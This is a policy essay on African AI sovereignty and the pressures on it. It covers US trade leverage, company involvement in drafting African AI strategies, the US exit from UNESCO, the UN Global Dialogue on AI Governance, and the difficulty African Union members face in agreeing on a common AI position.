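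USTR opened a formal review of South Africa's trade preferences in 2019, at the request of American film, music and publishing associations. President Cyril Ramaphosa sent the copyright bill back to parliament in 2020. Parliament passed it again in 2024, and he then referred it to the Constitutional Court. He gave constitutional reasons, and many South African authors and publishers also opposed the bill, so the review was at most one cause of the delay. The United States had imposed no penalty when the preference scheme lapsed at the end of 2020. The bill also matters for AI, because its fair use rule would probably let South African universities copy books and recordings to train models. American AI companies rely on the same rule in US courts.

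A dispute over second-hand clothes shows the effect of a threat more clearly. In 2016 the governments of the East African Community agreed to phase out imports of used clothing to help their own textile industries. American exporters complained, and the US government reviewed the countries' benefits under the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), which lets many African goods into the United States duty-free. Faced with losing these benefits, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda abandoned the joint plan. Rwanda kept its higher duties, and in 2018 President Trump suspended duty-free entry for Rwandan clothing.

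AGOA still gives Washington this kind of leverage, because the president decides every year which countries qualify. Congress let the act lapse in September 2025 and renewed it in early 2026, but only through the end of that year.

The United States used trade in the same way in the 1980s, against a policy much closer to AI sovereignty than anything UNESCO adopted. A 1984 Brazilian law reserved the market for small computers to Brazilian companies, and President Reagan ordered an investigation the following year. In 1987 Brazil's computer agency refused to let Microsoft license its MS-DOS operating system there, because a Brazilian company already made an equivalent. Reagan announced duties on 105 million dollars' worth of Brazilian goods. Within months Brazil allowed a newer version of MS-DOS, and Reagan shelved the duties. Brazil stopped reserving the market in the early 1990s, partly because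 its own businesses resented paying more for worse computers.

### What Washington objects to now

USTR (2026) published its latest annual report on foreign trade barriers on 31 March. Congress first required such reports in 1984, the year the United States left UNESCO. Melinda St. Louis of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes most of the report, summarises it in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026). USTR listed 34 jurisdictions with laws on moving data across borders, up from 27 a year earlier. The list included Kenya and Nigeria, and USTR also objected to both countries' taxes on digital services and to South African rules on data. CCIA (2026), a lobby for American technology companies, welcomed the report's attention to data localisation and restrictions on cloud services.

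USTR also treated some AI policies as trade barriers. The EU's AI Act was already on the list, and the 2026 report added the policies of five more jurisdictions. St. Louis names three: Japan, for subsidising its own AI capacity, and South Korea and Ecuador, for favouring domestic suppliers when their governments buy AI. In the 1970s American diplomats said that poorer countries should build up their own media instead of regulating foreign ones. An "Africa-first" purchasing rule of the kind the Kigali signatories promised in 2025 would fit the complaint against South Korea and Ecuador, though it would not stop anyone from using a foreign model.

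The US government does not seem to have taken a public position on Kenya's AI bill. It has complained about laws already in force and general conditions in the country. Ngugi (2026) reports in *From bribes to opaque tender deals* that the US Trade Representative called Kenya a place where only the "well-connected and powerful" win government contracts. Kenyans who preferred the American approach to AI brought it into the debate over the bill. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, argued that the American mix of existing laws and agency guidance suits a young industry better than the bill's EU-style risk categories, and that existing regulators, such as the central bank, could do much of the proposed commissioner's work.

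Kenya's draft AI policy is more likely than the bill to cause a trade dispute, because it would require "critical" systems to be hosted in Kenya. Kenya and the United States have been negotiating a trade agreement. The first round of talks in Washington covered digital trade and intellectual property, according to Capital Business' *Kenya, US reopen talks on new bilateral trade deal* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026) lists nine countries that had signed one of the Trump administration's "reciprocal" trade agreements by the spring, none of them African.

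Malaysia, one of the nine, shows what Kenya might have to accept. In October 2025 it agreed not to tax American companies' digital services and not to demand their source code as a condition of doing business. A country that made the second promise could not adopt a policy that the African Union's Peace and Security Council endorsed six months later. The agreement did not stop Malaysia from blocking Grok in January 2026.

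The threat of tariffs is weaker than it was in 2025 because the Supreme Court has since ruled Trump's reciprocal tariffs illegal, though other tariff laws remain. Kenya is also looking for other export markets. In January 2026 it reached a preliminary agreement with China for 98.2 per cent of its goods to enter duty-free, according to Bloomberg's *Kenya in China Trade Talks After Exclusion from Duty-Free Pact* (2026). The article also cites a report that Washington was pressing Kenya not to sign a substantive deal. Rich countries give way to US pressure too, as Canada did in June 2025 when it dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

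### Companies that help write the policy

Nigeria launched its AI strategy in April 2025. According to Just Security, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop behind it, and Google committed 2.1 million dollars to carrying out the strategy. The drafters promised that AI developed in Nigeria would serve the country better than "externally imposed models". They also said the strategy was guided by *AI Sprinters*, a report in which Google, which sells cloud services, recommended that governments adopt "cloud-first" policies without exception.

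In 1981 the heads of the news agencies met at Talloires and asked UNESCO not to write any rules for them. Google, Meta and Microsoft instead took part in drafting the African AI rules, which gives them more influence over the details and makes an open quarrel less likely. Google's 2.1 million dollars is a small sum for the company, but allowing for inflation it is about half of what all donors together had paid into UNESCO's communication fund by mid-1982.

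The African Union signed an agreement with Google on 17 February 2026 to "advance Africa's sovereign AI" (African Union, 2026). The announcement listed cloud infrastructure, skills, research and start-ups among the priorities, along with policy, governance and "responsible AI frameworks". Google announced a training programme for African public officials, a goal of training three million students and teachers by 2030, and free access to its Gemini Pro model and its research tool NotebookLM, which now work in some African languages, including Amharic.

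Two months later the Peace and Security Council's ministers called for data localisation and disclosure of source code. The two texts came from different parts of the African Union, and the announcement doesn't prevent the Commission from pursuing the ministers' requests. But officials who learn about AI on a Google course and draft frameworks under an agreement with Google will find it awkward to demand the company's source code.

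### Whether African governments can refuse

Just Security traces the problem to the idea of "development", around which African governments have organised their AI strategies. A ministry can use this idea to justify either resisting or welcoming a foreign company, so it does not help the ministry choose. The Continental AI Strategy did both, and listed technology companies as "development partners" alongside governments. Just Security calls instead for specific duties, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers, mental health care for people who label or moderate disturbing content, and rules on where companies must store African training data.

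The labour rules are the best of these suggestions, because an inspector can check them and the Strategy left out the workers they would protect. The storage rule would not keep the data from American courts if an American company held it.

A refusal can also lead to job losses. After workers sued in Nairobi, Meta moved its moderation of East African content to Accra. Scale AI, an American company that sells labelled data, closed its labelling platform in Kenya and Nigeria in March 2024. Regional labour rules would give companies less reason to make such moves.

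Supporters of partnership point to what African countries lack. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Munga (2026) argues that African countries need American technology to overcome shortages of talent, data and infrastructure. Munga wants Kenya to sign a "technology prosperity deal", a non-binding agreement like those the United States has signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. It would combine data centres, university exchanges, local language models and public finance. Most African strategies, including Kenya's, ask for such partnerships. A government also has more bargaining power over a package than a single ministry has over a free chatbot.

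Munga also acknowledges the drawbacks of the proposed deal, which would include market reforms to reduce "regulatory constraints that limit cross-border digital services". That might mean the data rules that USTR objects to. Munga warns of lock-in and of unrelated disputes disrupting deals, as when Washington paused its agreement with Britain. Promised infrastructure may not arrive either. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a billion-dollar investment in Kenya in 2024, but it has since run into trouble over its data centre's power supply.

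Parts of these deals differ in what they leave behind.

| Part of a deal | What the country keeps if the company leaves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People's skills | Officials learn on one company's products |
| Free chatbots | Very little | Users come to depend on them before the company sets a price |
| Cloud services | Its own data, if it can afford to move it | Moving costs grow every year |
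| Open speech recordings | All of them | The company's competitors abroad benefit too |
| Help with drafting policy | The policy | The company helps to choose its own rules |

By this measure, the training in the African Union's agreement is worth having, and the governance work is the part to drop or open to others. A ministry could publish companies' comments on a draft, as it would in an ordinary consultation. It could also pay for the drafting from its own budget, since drafting costs far less than a data centre.

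African institutions have blocked or questioned several health deals over their data terms. Kenya was the first African country to sign an agreement under a new American global health strategy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Kenyan courts halted it after petitioners argued that it gave foreigners broad access to sensitive data, in breach of the constitution and data protection law. Zimbabwe rejected a similar agreement because of its terms on data, and Zambia questioned the same clauses in negotiations. These deals offered money for health care, which is harder for a poor government to refuse than free chatbots.

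Nigeria has also enforced its law against a partner, Meta, which had helped create the workshop. In the month Nigeria launched the strategy, a tribunal there upheld the consumer commission's fine on the company. The commission is separate from the ministry promoting AI and acted under an existing consumer law. "Cannot say no" is therefore a fair criticism of the strategies, but not of the countries as long as their courts and regulators stay out of the partnerships.

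### The United States leaves UNESCO again

The United States told UNESCO on 22 July 2025 that it would leave, for the third time. The exit takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025). A State Department statement, *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization* (Bruce, 2025), objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member. The 2025 complaints were not about the media or AI, though Shultz's officials had complained in 1983 about UNESCO's hostility to a free press.

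Losing American money also hurts UNESCO less than it did in the 1980s. The American contribution to the regular budget was about 15 per cent of UNESCO's total funds in 1984–85. It is now 8 per cent, or about 75 million dollars in 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US is withdrawing from UNESCO for the third time* (2025). UNESCO had also managed without this money before, as the United States stopped paying after the vote on Palestine in 2011 and lost its voting rights in 2013, according to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO* (2025).

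UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, while the United States was outside the organisation. UNESCO staff have since helped with the Continental AI Strategy and Zimbabwe's national strategy, and an American foundation paid for the Zimbabwean work. Khaled el-Enany, the Egyptian who now heads UNESCO, wants it to become a "true moderator" of the global debate on AI's risks, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026).

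Other countries can now replace the money UNESCO loses when the United States leaves, which none could do in 1984. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in a statement quoted by The National (2025) that China became UNESCO's largest contributor after the previous American exit and increased its staff there.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 members. Governments met companies, academics and citizens' groups at the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States opposed the panel's membership in February 2026 and lost the vote by 117 to 2. An American official had already told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

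Every African member of the UN could take part in the Dialogue in Geneva, whereas Britain had invited only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to adopt rules or spend money, so African delegates could not leave with a fund or a binding promise. UNESCO's General Conference had more power in the 1970s, since its members could vote on a declaration. The Dialogue's lack of power also protects it from walkouts, because it can hardly produce a text alarming enough to justify one.

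The gathering did not end the imbalance it was meant to correct. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) describes participation as "formally broad" while control over "infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated". The MacBride report had made much the same complaint about news.

### Influence without an empire

Spiniello takes the word "empire" from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In her book *Digital Empires*, Bradford describes three centres of power over technology. The American model relies on private companies, the Chinese on state direction and industry, and the European on regulation. The American model spreads because American firms run platforms and cloud services around the world, the Chinese because China finances and equips telephone networks, and the European because companies abroad follow European law to keep access to a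 rich market.

Spiniello accepts this account of how power spreads but thinks it makes other countries look like mere recipients. The African Union has no single market to which it could deny access and no company like Google or Huawei, but it can agree on priorities before negotiators elsewhere have settled the wording. Spiniello therefore reads the Continental AI Strategy, the Malabo Convention, the Data Policy Framework and the African Commission's Declaration on free expression as one body of African rules.

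There is some evidence that this can work. In 2001 African governments asked the World Trade Organization to clarify whether its patent rules stopped them from buying cheaper HIV medicines. That November, members agreed that the rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health. African governments had no leverage as a market for medicines, but their request was precise, the epidemic was severe, and campaigners in rich countries supported them. A similarly precise request on AI might be for a guaranteed notice period before a developer withdraws a model from public hospitals.

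South Africa and the African Union had a vaguer success in November 2025, when they got *ubuntu*, the African principle that people depend on one another, into the declaration of the G20 group of large economies. In *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, Musoni and Mabika present the principle as a basis for joint rules on AI. The United States boycotted the G20 summit, and the other leaders adopted the declaration anyway. But Washington took over the chair for 2026 and announced that it would not invite South Africa. Including *ubuntu* was also an easy concession, since it doesn't oblige any company to do anything.

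Musoni and Mabika want Africa to write such rules with the European Union, which has experience of regulation and shares many of the African Union's stated aims. Working together would give African principles the market power they lack. Musoni and Mabika call the text from the two sides' summit in the same month weak, and it doesn't mention the African Union's own frameworks on AI and data. They add that European companies in Africa often put EU data protection law ahead of local law. The EU has postponed large parts of its AI Act, so African governments that copied it would be copying an unfinished law.

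### Fifty-five foreign policies

The African Union's 55 members have to agree with each other before it can influence others. The Institute for Security Studies' *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026) finds that they are most united on symbolic questions and less so on regime security, alliances or material interests. Its main example of a common position is the 2005 Ezulwini Consensus on African seats in the UN Security Council, which members have kept to for two decades without having to give anything up. The promised Common African Position on AI, by contrast, would involve money, data centres and relations with the United States and China.

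Governments' interests in AI already diverge. Kenya's ICT minister, William Kabogo, discussed "integration into the American AI stack" with the United States at a summit in India in early 2026, which means using American chips, clouds and models together. Munga describes Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa as swing states in the competition between American and Chinese technology. Such states can expect offers from both sides, and a common position would take away some of their freedom to accept them. China promised Africa 50 billion dollars at a summit in 2024, including money for digital projects, and each government wants its own share.

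The African Union cannot force its members to follow a common policy. The Institute for Security Studies notes that the Peace and Security Council has repeatedly expressed concern about foreign military bases but has no authority to stop a member from hosting one. Nor can it stop a member from signing a cloud contract. In February 2026 the African Union's leaders asked for five experts, one from each region, to draft a common foreign policy framework by January 2027. The institute recommends that members better coordinate their separate positions, since even the European Union, with far deeper economic ties, requires unanimity for its foreign policy.

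Agreement among a few African states may be more realistic than agreement among all of them. The East African retreat over used clothes shows that even a small group can split, but each of those countries had its own American benefits to lose. Five health ministries could agree on the tests a foreign AI model must pass before they buy it, without waiting for the other fifty.

### What an exit can do to a national law

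The American exit from UNESCO in 1984 hurt the new information order because the order existed mainly inside that organisation. Its supporters needed UNESCO to define it, fund it and present it as world opinion. They gave the programme up in 1989 partly because they wanted the Americans back. Kenya's parliament can pass an AI law, and Kenyan courts can enforce it, without UNESCO's support and whether or not the United States is a member.

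Repeated use has also weakened the US threat to disengage. The United States withdrew from a European anti-corruption body in September 2026, after announcing in January that it would leave 66 international organisations, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). A state that is leaving anyway has little to offer in return for changes to a text. In July 2026 Washington threatened to reassess its funding and engagement over a new term for Volker Turk, the UN human rights chief, but the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to give him four more years (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*).

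Leaving UNESCO may even backfire on the United States over free expression. In the 1970s, American, British and Canadian delegates stayed and argued until UNESCO dropped a draft clause that made states responsible for their news media. If UNESCO's members write new guidance on synthetic content after 2026, the United States will be unable to vote against a vague ban on "harmful" material, and African ministries will be able to cite whatever the remaining members agree on.

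A US exit from UNESCO still has some indirect effect. UNESCO will have less money to help ministries draft AI rules, and those ministries may turn to companies instead. Washington has also moved its AI diplomacy to other forums, much as it pushed copyright and trade in services into the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization after it left UNESCO in 1984. In May 2026, its technology prosperity deals and Pax Silica, a coalition on the AI supply chain with fourteen signatories, had no African members. Rules made in such groups can become the standards that come with the products African buyers receive, even though no African delegate discussed them.

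Trade threats are much more effective against a national law than UNESCO votes. Brazil was not defying any UNESCO vote when it reserved its computer market for domestic firms, but it yielded when Reagan threatened its exports. Clothing is Kenya's largest duty-free export to the United States and employs tens of thousands of Kenyans. If Kenya's government requires lenders or hospitals to run their AI on machines in the country, its trade ministry will have to consider what US retaliation could cost the clothing factories.
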